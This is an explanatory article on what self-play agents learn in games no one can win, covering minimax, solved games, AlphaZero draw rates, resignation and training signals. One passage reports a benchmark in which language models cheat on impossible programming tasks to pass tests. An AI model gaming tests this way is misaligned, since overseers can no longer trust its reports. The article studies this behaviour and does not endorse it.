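# What Self-Play Agents Learn When a Game Has No Winning Strategy

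## What it means for a game to have no winning strategy

In game theory, a winning strategy is a complete plan of play that wins against every reply an opponent could make. Many familiar games have none. Two careful players of tic-tac-toe draw every time, and in rock-paper-scissors each choice loses to one of the others. In an auction where the runner-up also has to pay, the winner can still lose money.

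Computer programs now learn many games by self-play, training against their current selves or earlier versions. Because the training rewards winning, it is not obvious what a program will learn to do in a game where no player can force a win. It may settle for a draw, switch between strategies without improving, learn to beat weak opponents, stall, or reach outcomes where both sides lose. It is also unclear whether any of these behaviors would show that the program recognizes it can't force a win. The answers depend on the kind of game, and distinguishing the kinds requires some vocabulary.

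### Strategies, equilibria and the value of a game

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can go. A strategy is a full set of instructions for every situation that could come up, so a strategy for the second player at tic-tac-toe includes a reply to each of the nine possible opening moves and to everything that might follow. A pure strategy fixes every choice in advance. A mixed strategy picks among pure ones with set probabilities, such as a one-in-three chance each for rock, paper and scissors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of self-play on these textbook definitions.

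In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, tic-tac-toe, chess and rock-paper-scissors are zero-sum. The bidding war is not zero-sum, because the seller keeps both payments and both bidders can lose money.

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent strategy. Paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

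Two-player zero-sum games have an extra property that makes them far easier to reason about. Suppose a player had to announce a strategy, possibly a mixed one, before the opponent chose. That looks like a serious handicap. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it costs nothing: as Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, explain it, there is an amount that one player can guarantee to gain on average, and the other can guarantee to lose no more than that, even if each knows the other's strategy. In symbols, with u(s, t) for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy s and the second uses t:

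maxₛ minₜ u(s, t) = minₜ maxₛ u(s, t) = v

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second picks the most damaging reply. In the middle, the second player commits first. The number v is the game value, the payoff a player can guarantee when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors with only pure strategies, whoever commits first loses, so the left side would be −1 and the middle +1. Allowing mixed strategies makes both 0.

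The game value also provides a baseline for measuring imperfect play. A strategy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it beyond the game value. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper beats it every time. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, since an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Playing all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

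### Why a value of zero is the ordinary case

A two-player zero-sum game is symmetric if both players have the same strategies and the payoffs do not depend on which player is which, so that u(s, t) = −u(t, s). Every such game has value zero, and the reason fits in two lines:

u(s, s) = −u(s, s), so every strategy scores exactly 0 against itself.

No strategy s can therefore guarantee more than 0 against all opponents, because one possible opponent plays s.

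The same argument applies to the second player, so the value must be zero. An online explainer, *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero sum games*, makes the same point by noting that a player who scored less than zero could copy the opponent's strategy and get zero instead, so the original pair of strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

Chess is not symmetric, since White moves first. But a coin toss for colours makes it symmetric, as the same explainer points out, and so does any other arrangement that gives each player both sides equally often. A program that trains by playing itself from both sides is therefore playing a game of value zero, whatever the rules. Fair contests normally have no strategy that beats every opponent.

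The coin toss averages over two games, though, so the average would be zero whether White could force a win or each side could force a draw. In the first case, two perfect players would each win with White and lose with Black. In the second, they would draw every game. One has to look at the game after the toss to tell these cases apart.

### Four ways for a win to be out of reach

In games like chess and tic-tac-toe, the players move in turn, see everything and always reach an end. *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) proves that in every such "chess-like" game, meaning one that ends in a win, a loss or a draw, either one player has a winning strategy or each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. The usual method behind such results is backward induction, which starts from the finished positions and works back to the opening, labelling each position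 with the best result that the player to move can reach from it. For tic-tac-toe the opening position's label is a draw, and the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) places both tic-tac-toe and draughts among the games that are drawn with perfect play.

In *The fundamental theorem of finite games*, Hamkins (2025) distinguishes two things people might mean when they call chess a draw. They might mean that neither player can force a win, or that both players have a definite method for never losing. The second claim sounds much stronger, but it follows from the first in a finite game with open, alternating moves.

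In rock-paper-scissors, the players choose at the same moment, so neither can force a win or a draw. A player can secure only an average of zero over many rounds, and only by randomizing. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) shows that a symmetric zero-sum game has a safe pure strategy except when every action is beaten by some other action. Such a game always has a safe choice if there are only two actions, because they cannot both beat each other.

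Rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive, since rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. But a non-transitive game does not always require players to randomize. Duersch and colleagues add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors that no other action beats. The original three still beat one another in a cycle, but a player can ignore them and play the fourth. A learning agent that keeps cycling in such a game has therefore failed to settle on an unbeaten action, whereas plain rock-paper-scissors has no such action.

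The other two kinds of game are not zero-sum. In a mutual-loss game, the equilibrium leaves every player worse off than another available outcome would. The classic case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess or lie. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, a lone confessor serves 1 year while the partner serves 8. They serve 7 years each if both confess and 2 each if both lie. Whatever the partner does, confessing shortens a suspect's sentence by a year (1 instead of 2, or 7 instead of 8). Both therefore confess and serve 7 years, although they would have served only 2 if both had lied.

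In an escalation contest, each side keeps paying to stay in, the loser's payments are not returned, and either side may quit. For example, Ann and Ben bid for a $20 note in steps of $1, and both must pay their last bid. Ann has bid $19 and Ben $18. If Ben stops, he loses $18. If he bids $20 and Ann stops, he breaks even. But Ann would then lose $19, whereas if she bids $21 and Ben stops, she loses only $1. Each raise looks sensible on its own, as long as the other side might quit next, but by this stage the two together are already paying far more than the note is worth. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the bidding war has an exit option, an action that ends or avoids the contest. Ann and Ben could have stopped at any step or never started. The two kinds of game can overlap, since an escalation contest usually leaves both sides worse off if neither quits early.

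A player in a lost position is in none of these situations. In Go-Moku, a five-in-a-row game, the first player can force a win, so the second player lacks a winning strategy only because the opponent has one. The same thing can happen partway through a drawn game. If X opens in a corner at tic-tac-toe and O replies on an edge square instead of in the centre, X can force a win. O's position then has a value of −1, and resigning gives up only the chance that X blunders. Resigning at the start would have given up a draw. An agent that resigns lost positions has learned something useful, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle a game that neither side can force a win in.

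### Solved games, and how much a solution covers

People can know that a game is a draw without knowing how to force one, so researchers grade solutions by how much they provide. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. For example, mathematicians have proved that the first player can force a win in the board game Hex, but no one knows how to do it on large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the value from the start of the game against any opponent. A strong solution gives the value and the best play in every position that legal moves can produce.

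*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) announced a weak solution to checkers after a computation that began in 1989 and ran almost without a break. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends. They worked backwards to compute the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the opening until every line that mattered reached one of these positions. They estimated that this search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions. The computation showed that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, as strong players had expected for decades, and it produced a program that never loses with either colour.

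Sixteen years later, *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that standard 8 × 8 Othello is also a draw. Takizawa predicted the results of 2,587 early positions, chosen so that the opening position had to be a draw if every prediction was correct. Confirming the predictions required solving about 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 squares still empty, and searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total.

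Neither result amounts to perfect play in the everyday sense, because a weak solution of a drawn game only has to guarantee a draw. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that if one side makes a losing mistake, their proof does not necessarily show how to win. Takizawa's Othello program is likewise not guaranteed to punish a blunder. Finding the best reply to every possible mistake can take much more computation, even for a program that itself always plays perfectly. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) did this for a smaller 6 × 6 Othello with a search of 43 billion positions, compared with 1.3 billion for the weak solution.

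*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris, Morabaraba, and Lasker Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) shows a limitation of strong solutions. In Nine Men's Morris, an old board game that is also a draw, a program that follows the strong solution treats all drawn positions as equally good, even though some are comfortable for one player and leave the other a single mistake from losing. As a result, the program often draws even against novices. The paper therefore computes an ultra-strong solution, which ranks the draws to raise the chance of doing better than the game value against a fallible opponent. Similarly, a learning agent that draws every game may be flawless by the standard of game value and still miss chances to win.

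Chess had not been solved even in the weakest sense by September 2026, when Elon Musk wrote that it "will be fully solved one day", a remark Dornbusch (2026) discusses in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*. Hamkins thinks that probably neither side has a winning strategy, and notes that about half of top-level championship games end in draws. That is decent evidence about strong human players but much weaker evidence about perfect play, which nobody has seen. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, so a computational proof like the one for checkers is a long way off.

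Seven (2026) showed in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* that abolishing the draw-by-repetition rules would not change the value of chess, so if chess is a draw, those rules are not the reason. A player who can force a win can do so without any position occurring twice. The proof uses the rules that end a game as a draw after a long enough run of quiet moves, meaning moves that are neither captures nor pawn moves. It assigns each winning position a number, the length of the longest such run that could already have been played with the win still intact. This number rises with every further quiet move along the winning line, so if the line returned to an earlier position, that position's number would have to be greater than itself.

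### Learning by playing oneself

Self-play is a much looser procedure than solving a game, which requires proving something about every line that matters. In its plainest form, a program starts with a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a strategy, that may be close to random. It plays many games against a copy of itself, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make moves that led to reward more likely. The adjusted policy becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats. The program learns only from how its current policy does against the latest version of itself. It doesn't use the value of the game or check whether a win is possible. A common variant, fictitious self-play, draws opponents from all the earlier versions instead of only the latest.

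Population-based training replaces the single learner with several, which train against one another. Many versions copy the successful agents and drop the rest. Another family of methods lets the population grow, and Zhang and colleagues describe the loop roughly as follows:

1. Start with one or more policies.
2. Choose a mix of opponents from the policies found so far.
3. Train a new policy until it is close to a best response to that mix.
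4. Add it to the population and measure how the members do against one another.
5. Use the results to choose a new mix of opponents, and go back to step 3.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the choice of opponents matters. A plain self-play learner that switches to the best response each time cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. In the double oracle algorithm, the learner instead responds to the equilibrium mix of the strategies found so far. Starting from rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the learner adds scissors. The equilibrium among all three is to play each equally often, and no new strategy can gain anything against that mix.

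Proofs that this general type of learning converges cover only some kinds of game. Zhang and colleagues describe plain self-play as effective in transitive games, where strategies can be ranked from worst to best, and liable to cycle in non-transitive ones. An older result concerns fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far. In two-player zero-sum games in general, these averages approach an equilibrium. Endriss (2024), in the lecture slides *Zero-Sum Games*, says that both this result and the minimax theorem hold for zero-sum games but not for games in general. The explainer on symmetric games proves a related result for a large population of players. If only a small fraction switch to a best response at any moment, the exploitability of the whole population shrinks exponentially towards zero. If everybody switches at once, the population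 cycles again, as in rock-paper-scissors.

These proofs also assume exact best responses, and a neural network trained on a finite number of games finds only approximate ones. For drawn games and games of randomizing, the theory therefore gives a reasonable idea of where a careful learner should end up, but does not guarantee that a particular training run will get there. It offers less guidance for mutual-loss games and escalation contests. Outside zero-sum games, the counterpart of exploitability does not necessarily fall when players switch to better strategies, so the argument for convergence no longer holds. Learners can also converge on a bad outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two learners can easily settle on the equilibrium of seven years in prison each.

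## What would count as recognizing that a game cannot be won

A program that draws ten thousand games of tic-tac-toe against itself may have learned that neither side can win, or it may only have learned moves that happen to produce draws. The score alone doesn't tell these apart. A workable definition of recognizing futility is behaving as though winning is out of reach, and researchers can check for that in four ways:

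1. Value test: the agent's estimate of a position matches the position's true value.
2. Outcome test: its games against competent opponents end at that value.
3. Exit test: it takes an exit option, such as a draw offer, when exiting pays better than playing on.
4. Spending test: it stops paying, in money, time or risk, for a win it cannot get.

An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. A program that looks up tic-tac-toe positions in a complete table has perfect values and never loses, but it will keep playing as long as someone starts new games. Two beginners who both overlook their winning moves can draw a game that each expected to win. In the bidding war for a $20 note, a bidder can correctly predict a loss and still raise. A program that resigns every game on its first move never plays on for an unreachable win, but it turns draws into losses, so a fair exit test has to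 include games worth continuing.

An agent can put less effort into a game it cannot win without trying to end it, so the two behaviors need separate tests. A chess program that has no way to offer a draw could still play quickly and safely in a position that neither side can win.

### Why a value of zero is ambiguous

The value test looks like the easiest to run, since many self-play programs produce a value estimate for every position. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play, gives a single number between −1 and 1. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, describe it as an estimate of the expected result, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If W, D and L are the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, the estimate is

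v = W − L

and the chance of a draw has dropped out. Very different forecasts therefore get the same value:

| Win / draw / loss (%) | Value if a draw counts as 0 | Value if a draw counts as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 | 0 |

A value of 0 can mean that the program predicts a certain draw, or that it predicts a decisive game which either side is equally likely to win. The value alone doesn't show which.

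Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's method, has predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately since 2019. Its *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) compares two drawn games from the same computer championship final. In one, the rival engine Stockfish showed a score of 0.0 on every move from the 22nd onwards, but Leela gave both sides solid winning chances and put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50. In the other, Leela forecast a dead draw from early on.

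The distinction doesn't always affect what a program should do. Under normal scoring, all three forecasts in the table are worth 0, so a program that maximizes its average score has no reason to prefer one. The distinction matters when a draw is worth something else. In "Armageddon" chess, a draw counts as a loss for White, so White should prefer the gamble to the dead draw. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a setting for this, but reports that an earlier version had little effect on which openings the program chose, so a program can have the right forecast and still make little use of it.

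Even a win/draw/loss forecast describes only how games between fallible players tend to end, not whether a win is possible. Under perfect play each chess position has one definite result, so a forecast of 50% wins and 50% losses cannot be right for any position. In 2023, Leela's strong networks estimated the chance of a draw from the starting position at about 58%, whereas Tomašev and colleagues note the common hypothesis that perfect play leads to a draw. Both could be correct, because Leela's estimate is for fallible players.

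### Checking a program against solved endgames

A strict value test needs positions whose true result people know. Chess has many, because researchers have computed the result of every endgame with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) ran Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. They counted a mistake whenever Leela's move changed the true result, for example from a win to a draw.

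Without looking ahead, an early network that played almost at random made about 2.06 million mistakes, and a strong network made 47,586. When the strong network ran 400 simulated continuations before each move, it made 714 mistakes, or roughly one in 29,000 positions. That comes close to passing the outcome test, at least in these small endgames.

The value estimates behind such play can still be badly wrong. In one position, two king moves kept a win and a third led to a draw. On a scale where 1 is a certain win, the network valued the drawing move at 0.9144, although neither side could win after it, and the better of the two winning moves at 0.8501. The program still chose the drawing move after 1,600 simulations and switched to a winning one only at about 12,000. With enough search, a program can pass the outcome test in a position where its network fails the value test.

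Draws caused particular trouble where they were rare. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions were draws, and without search the strong network made mistakes in 2% of them, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. In many of the other endgames, it handled draws better than wins.

### Resignation in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go entirely from self-play and could resign. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how. Before each move, the program ran a search that produced a value for the current position and for each position it could move to. It resigned if the current value and the best next value were both below a set threshold.

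Resignation was meant to save computation on clearly lost games, but if the threshold was too high, the program would give up games it could have won by playing on. To measure how often these false resignations happened, the team turned resignation off in 10% of self-play games, about 2,500 of the 25,000 in each round of training, and played those games to the end. The training system automatically adjusted the threshold to keep the share of false resignations below 5%.

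This is only partly learned recognition. The program learned its values from experience, and the threshold adapted to the results, but the designers wrote the rule that connects a low value to quitting and chose the 5% target. The network could not choose to resign, because its move output had only 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. More training could make it better at estimating when a game was lost, but could not teach it to resign more or less readily.

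Adding a "resign" move would not have solved this, because the reward gave no reason to use one. Suppose a player in a bad position still has a chance q of winning. Then:

resigning pays −1
playing on pays q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If playing on carries no penalty, it is never worse than resigning, and it is better whenever the opponent might blunder. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, resigning is better only if playing on carries a penalty c greater than 2q, where q is the probability of still winning. Playing on used the designers' computing time, but AlphaGo Zero's reward included no penalty for it.

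The rule also covers only lost positions. A similar rule for draws would need the draw probability as well as the value, because a chess program that stopped whenever its value was close to 0 would abandon sharp, evenly matched games along with those almost certain to be drawn.

Some chess programs have learned to resign, but they learned it from people. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million online games between humans, treating resignation as another possible move. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did and in only 0.1% of those where the human played on. The designers still added a rule that Allie resigns only if its value estimate is also below −0.9.

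In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) gave a similar model a separate output for predicting resignation. It predicted 44.9% of human resignations, and 29.2% of its resignation predictions were correct, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance, since people resigned in only that share of the test positions. For a version without access to the players' clocks, only 19.5% of these predictions were correct. The time players have left evidently affects when they resign, so a model that imitates them well is learning about more than whether the position is lost.

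### Making it worthwhile to quit

Experiments on language models test the role of rewards more directly, although they use tasks with no opponent. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave five models Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. The models never refused a puzzle unprompted, however hard. Explicitly encouraging them to admit defeat eliminated less than 20% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles.

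The usual training reward helps explain this, because it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an honest refusal. If a model has a chance p of solving the puzzle, its average reward is p for trying and 0 for refusing, so it should always try. Guan and colleagues changed the rewards to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward for trying is then 2p − 1, so refusing is better whenever p is below one half.

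The second obstacle was that a model that never refuses can't learn from its own attempts that refusing gets a higher reward than a wrong answer. So the team rewrote the endings of failed attempts as refusals and added these to the training data with a reward of 0. After training with both changes, the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for one model, and from 78.6% to 1.0% for a larger one.

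The experiment is also relevant to the spending test. Another of the models produced two to three times as much text when it attempted puzzles it usually failed as when it refused. But a better solver might have succeeded at those puzzles, so knowing that they were beyond the model is different from knowing that nobody could win.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closer to that, with programming tasks that have no legitimate solution, so a model can pass the tests only by cheating. Its agents normally had to keep submitting attempts. When they could instead stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 seems to have come from having no option to stop.

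The instructions also told the models to use the exit when they found errors in the task, which may have prompted them to look for errors. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses a design that can separate the effect of having the option to quit from the effect of being told when to use it. One group of agents gets no mention of quitting, a second is told only that it may quit at any time, and a third is also told to quit if the task looks ambiguous or risky.

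### The argument in *WarGames*

The best-known story about a machine recognizing futility is the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer is about to launch a nuclear attack. Its creator, Stephen Falken, says earlier in the film that he could never teach it futility, "that there's a time when you should just give up" (Movie Mistakes, *Quotes from John Wood movies and TV shows*). At the climax, the characters make the computer play tic-tac-toe against itself by setting the number of players to zero, an idea the screenwriters got from hackers, according to Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames*. After many draws, the computer goes through its nuclear war scenarios, finds no winner in any of them, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play".

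As an argument, this needs four premises:

1. Self-play teaches the computer the value of the game.
2. The computer has an exit option, so it can decline to play.
3. Declining pays better than playing.
4. What it learns from tic-tac-toe carries over to nuclear war.

The first premise is plausible for tic-tac-toe, which a program can solve completely, although a run of draws proves little by itself. It is much less plausible for war. Nobody has a table of true results for nuclear war, so the computer's values can only be as good as the assumptions in its simulations. A nuclear exchange without a winner also differs from a draw, because both sides suffer a terrible loss instead of scoring 0. Neither the formula W − L nor a three-way forecast can represent an outcome in which both sides lose.

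The problem with the second premise is that tic-tac-toe has no exit action, because the program can only pick an empty square on each turn. Learning can make the available actions more or less likely, but it cannot add a new one, so the agent cannot learn to decline however many draws it plays. It could have perfect value estimates and still start the next game. The film's computer can stop, but nothing in the tic-tac-toe games would have taught it to. Having an exit action is also not enough to make an agent use it. Guan and colleagues' models could have refused from the start, and *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports that language models in 21 simulated nuclear crises never used any of the eight options for giving ground.

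If a draw and not playing are both worth 0, a tic-tac-toe program has no reason to prefer either. Falken calls the game pointless because there is no way to win, but that alone doesn't make quitting better than drawing. In a nuclear war, staying out is better than mutual destruction, but one side cannot avoid war on its own. If it stands down and the other side attacks anyway, it still loses, so the value of not playing depends on what the opponent will do.

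The largest leap is the transfer from tic-tac-toe to nuclear war. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for each of the nine chess variants they studied, even where the only change was a ban on castling. They were comparing the variants, not testing transfer, so their study does not show that transfer would have failed. But a network of this kind learns values for positions in one particular game, and a tic-tac-toe board has no obvious counterpart in a missile exchange. The film partly avoids the problem by having the computer run the war scenarios as well. On that reading, the computer gets only the idea of checking whether anyone can win from tic-tac-toe, and it learns from the simulations that nobody can win the war.

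Language models may be better able to transfer a general habit of quitting to new tasks. Guan and colleagues trained their models only on Countdown, tested them on both Countdown and Sudoku, and reported less futile reasoning with no loss of performance on either. This is still a smaller transfer than the one in the film, since both tasks are number puzzles without an opponent.

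## Self-play in board games that end in draws

Chess provides the clearest evidence that self-play programs end up drawing when neither side seems able to force a win. Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play itself at standard chess 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. Draws made up 88.2% of the fast games and 97.9% of the slow ones.

### AlphaZero against itself

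The same thing happened in every variant:

| Game | Change to the rules | Draws at 1 second (%) | Draws at 1 minute (%) | White's score at 1 second (%) | White's score at 1 minute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 88.2 | 97.9 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| No-castling | No castling | 84.4 | 96.8 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first 10 moves | 90.0 | 98.5 | 51.0 | 50.4 |
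| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 88.9 | 98.8 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 | 51.1 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can always move two squares | 71.9 | 89.4 | 56.8 | 54.0 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from their third rank | 81.0 | 96.4 | 53.6 | 50.9 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can move backwards | 91.6 | 99.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can move sideways | 88.2 | 98.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 |
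| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 87.8 | 98.1 | 52.6 | 50.8 |

White's score counts a win as 1 and a draw as one half, so 50% means moving first gave no advantage. In classical chess, White scored 54.1% in the games at the end of training, 51.8% at one second per move and 50.8% at one minute per move.

The first of these drops is hard to interpret because the training games included extra randomness to make the program explore. The second is easier to interpret because the same network played both sets of games, so the additional draws came from longer search rather than further learning. As in the chess endgames that Haque and colleagues tested, search corrected mistakes that the network would have made without it.

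The exact percentages also depend on how the researchers varied the games. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), a later article on the same experiments, notes that all of AlphaZero's games at a given speed would have been identical without added randomness. The program therefore picked the first 20 moves (10 by each side) partly at random, favouring moves its search had examined most. Some of the decisive games may have started with a poor random choice.

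If White could force a win in classical chess, strong enough play would eventually turn draws into White wins. At the speeds tested, White's score instead fell when the players had longer to think. This is decent evidence that perfect play leads to a draw, but both sides used the same network and could have overlooked the same winning plan. The evidence is weaker for Torpedo, where White still scored 54.0% at one minute per move. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that all the variants may be drawn and that some are just harder to play.

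Changing the rules of chess to discourage draws had surprisingly little effect. Stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, normally gives the losing side a draw. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports that making it a win for the other side reduced draws by only 2.4% at one second per move and 0.8% at one minute.

AlphaZero also discovered for itself one of Black's best-known openings for getting a draw. When White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, AlphaZero's network strongly favours the Berlin Defence, which Vladimir Kramnik used in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov. Chess engines of the time rated the resulting endgame as clearly better for White, but modern engines rate most of these positions as equal.

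Tomašev and colleagues measured how far this preference narrowed the program's play. They converted the network's move probabilities for the next 20 moves into an equivalent number of equally likely sequences. That number was about 2 × 10¹⁰ after the king's pawn opening and 6.75 × 10¹² after White opened with a knight move. White's main reply to the Berlin is to castle, and in the variant without castling, the number after the king's pawn opening was about 40 times higher. In classical chess, AlphaZero had evidently learned a fairly specific way to neutralize the king's pawn opening.

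### Engine championships and imposed openings

Results from computer chess championships seem to contradict this. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, the two best programs play a 100-game final. Chessdom, a chess news site, lists the results of every final won by Stockfish, the strongest engine of recent years. The number of draws has fallen sharply:

| Season | Dates | Draws in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
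| 14 | November 2018 – February 2019 | 81 |
| 16 | July – October 2019 | 81 |
| 21 | May – August 2021 | 74 |
| 25 | August – October 2023 | 50 |
| 27 | October 2024 – January 2025 | 47 |
| 28 | June – September 2025 | 43 |
| 29 | January – April 2026 | 36 |

Engines improved over this period, so weaker play is an unlikely explanation. The choice of openings is a much more likely one. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that Jeroen Noomen chose the openings for that final, leaving the engines almost no choice. The engines played each opening twice, swapping colours in between. Organizers can therefore impose an opening that favours one side without being unfair to either engine. If the advantage is large enough, each engine wins with the favoured side, so both games are decisive but the pair is tied.

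Fixing the opening can change how often AlphaZero draws and which side wins more games. Tomašev and colleagues had the program play 1,000 fast games of classical chess from each of four openings that experts consider slightly inferior. Between 70% and 78% of the games from each opening were draws, compared with 88% when AlphaZero chose its own openings. In the King's Gambit, where White offers a pawn on the second move, Black won 234 games and White won 63. Without a fixed opening, Black won about 4% of the fast games.

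Without imposed openings, strong engines draw almost every game. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a November 2025 post on a computer chess forum, Uski describes 100-game matches between two versions of Stockfish from the normal starting position. With a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, 98% of the games were draws, and with twice as much time all of them were. Uski concluded that chess was solved. Another member pointed out that an unbroken run of draws between engines does not strictly prove that perfect play leads to a draw. Two versions of one program are also likely to have similar weaknesses.

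In the season 27 final, the tournament's own draw rule stopped 44% of all games, according to My TCEC Experience, and endgame tables settled another 34%. The engines did not end the drawn games by agreement. People had supplied the rule for stopping, as they had for resignation in AlphaGo Zero.

### How draws weaken the training signal

For a program that is still learning, frequent draws can make further progress harder. Many self-play systems, including most of those that train language models on games, use a method called policy gradient. One round of training goes roughly like this:

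1. The program plays a batch of games against a copy of itself, and each player receives a return R of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
2. The training algorithm estimates the return that the player could have expected, called the baseline b.
3. It subtracts the baseline from the return. The difference, R − b, is the advantage.
4. It makes the moves from games with a positive advantage more likely, and those from games with a negative advantage less likely.

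In symbols, the update is the average over all games of

(R − b) ∇ log π(moves)

where π(moves) is the probability that the policy gave to the moves it played, and ∇ log π(moves) is the direction in which to adjust the network to make them more likely. The algorithm does this for each player separately, because the two returns in a zero-sum game always add up to zero and their total gives it nothing to improve.

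Suppose a program plays the same side of tic-tac-toe five times, draws four games and loses one, with a return of 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A common baseline is the average return of the other games in the group. For the lost game, the baseline is 0, so the advantage is −1. For each drawn game, the baseline is −1/4, so the advantage is +1/4. The algorithm makes the moves in the lost game less likely and those in the drawn games slightly more likely, so the program can learn to draw even though it receives no reward for a draw.

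Once all five games are draws, every return is 0, every baseline is 0, and every advantage is 0. The program gets no information about which of its moves were better. Changing the baseline doesn't help. Suppose it is −0.2, so that every drawn game has an advantage of +0.2. The algorithm then encourages whatever moves the program happened to play. But the probabilities of all possible moves must add up to 1, so these pushes cancel out on average:

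Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over every possible move a. If all the moves lead to the same return, a nonzero advantage adds only random noise.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, measured how often this problem might arise. They trained four language models by self-play, either on three fixed games (tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game) or on a much broader set that included variants of 29 games. The table compares the share of draws in the first and last 20 of 200 training steps, using the same method for calculating baselines:

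| Model | Three fixed games (%) | Broad set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1 → 25.0 | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5 → 30.7 | 4.2 → 15.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 12.7 → 29.4 | 3.4 → 10.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 9.9 → 30.7 | 3.0 → 12.5 |

Draws remained much rarer on the larger set, and Li and colleagues conclude that its breadth removes the problem. But draws still became two to four times as common during training, about the same proportional increase as on the fixed games. With a new method of calculating baselines, the share of draws fell from 7.4% to 5.3% for the smallest model but rose to between 11% and 14% for the other three. Longer training might have produced many more draws on the larger set too.

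Li and colleagues also kept draws down through their choice of games. They rejected any new game that always ended in a draw under random play, or in which two simple score-maximizing programs produced a winner less than a quarter of the time. This is a sensible way to keep a training signal, but it means the study shows little about how a learner copes with a game that has to end in a draw.

With 31% of games drawn, more than two-thirds still had a winner, so the signal had weakened but not disappeared. The smallest model's scores on reasoning tests kept improving throughout its training on the three fixed games. Losing the signal is not always a problem, because a program that already plays a drawn game perfectly has nothing left to learn about securing the draw. It is a problem when two copies draw because neither exploits the other's mistakes, since the returns are then the same as those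 from perfect play.

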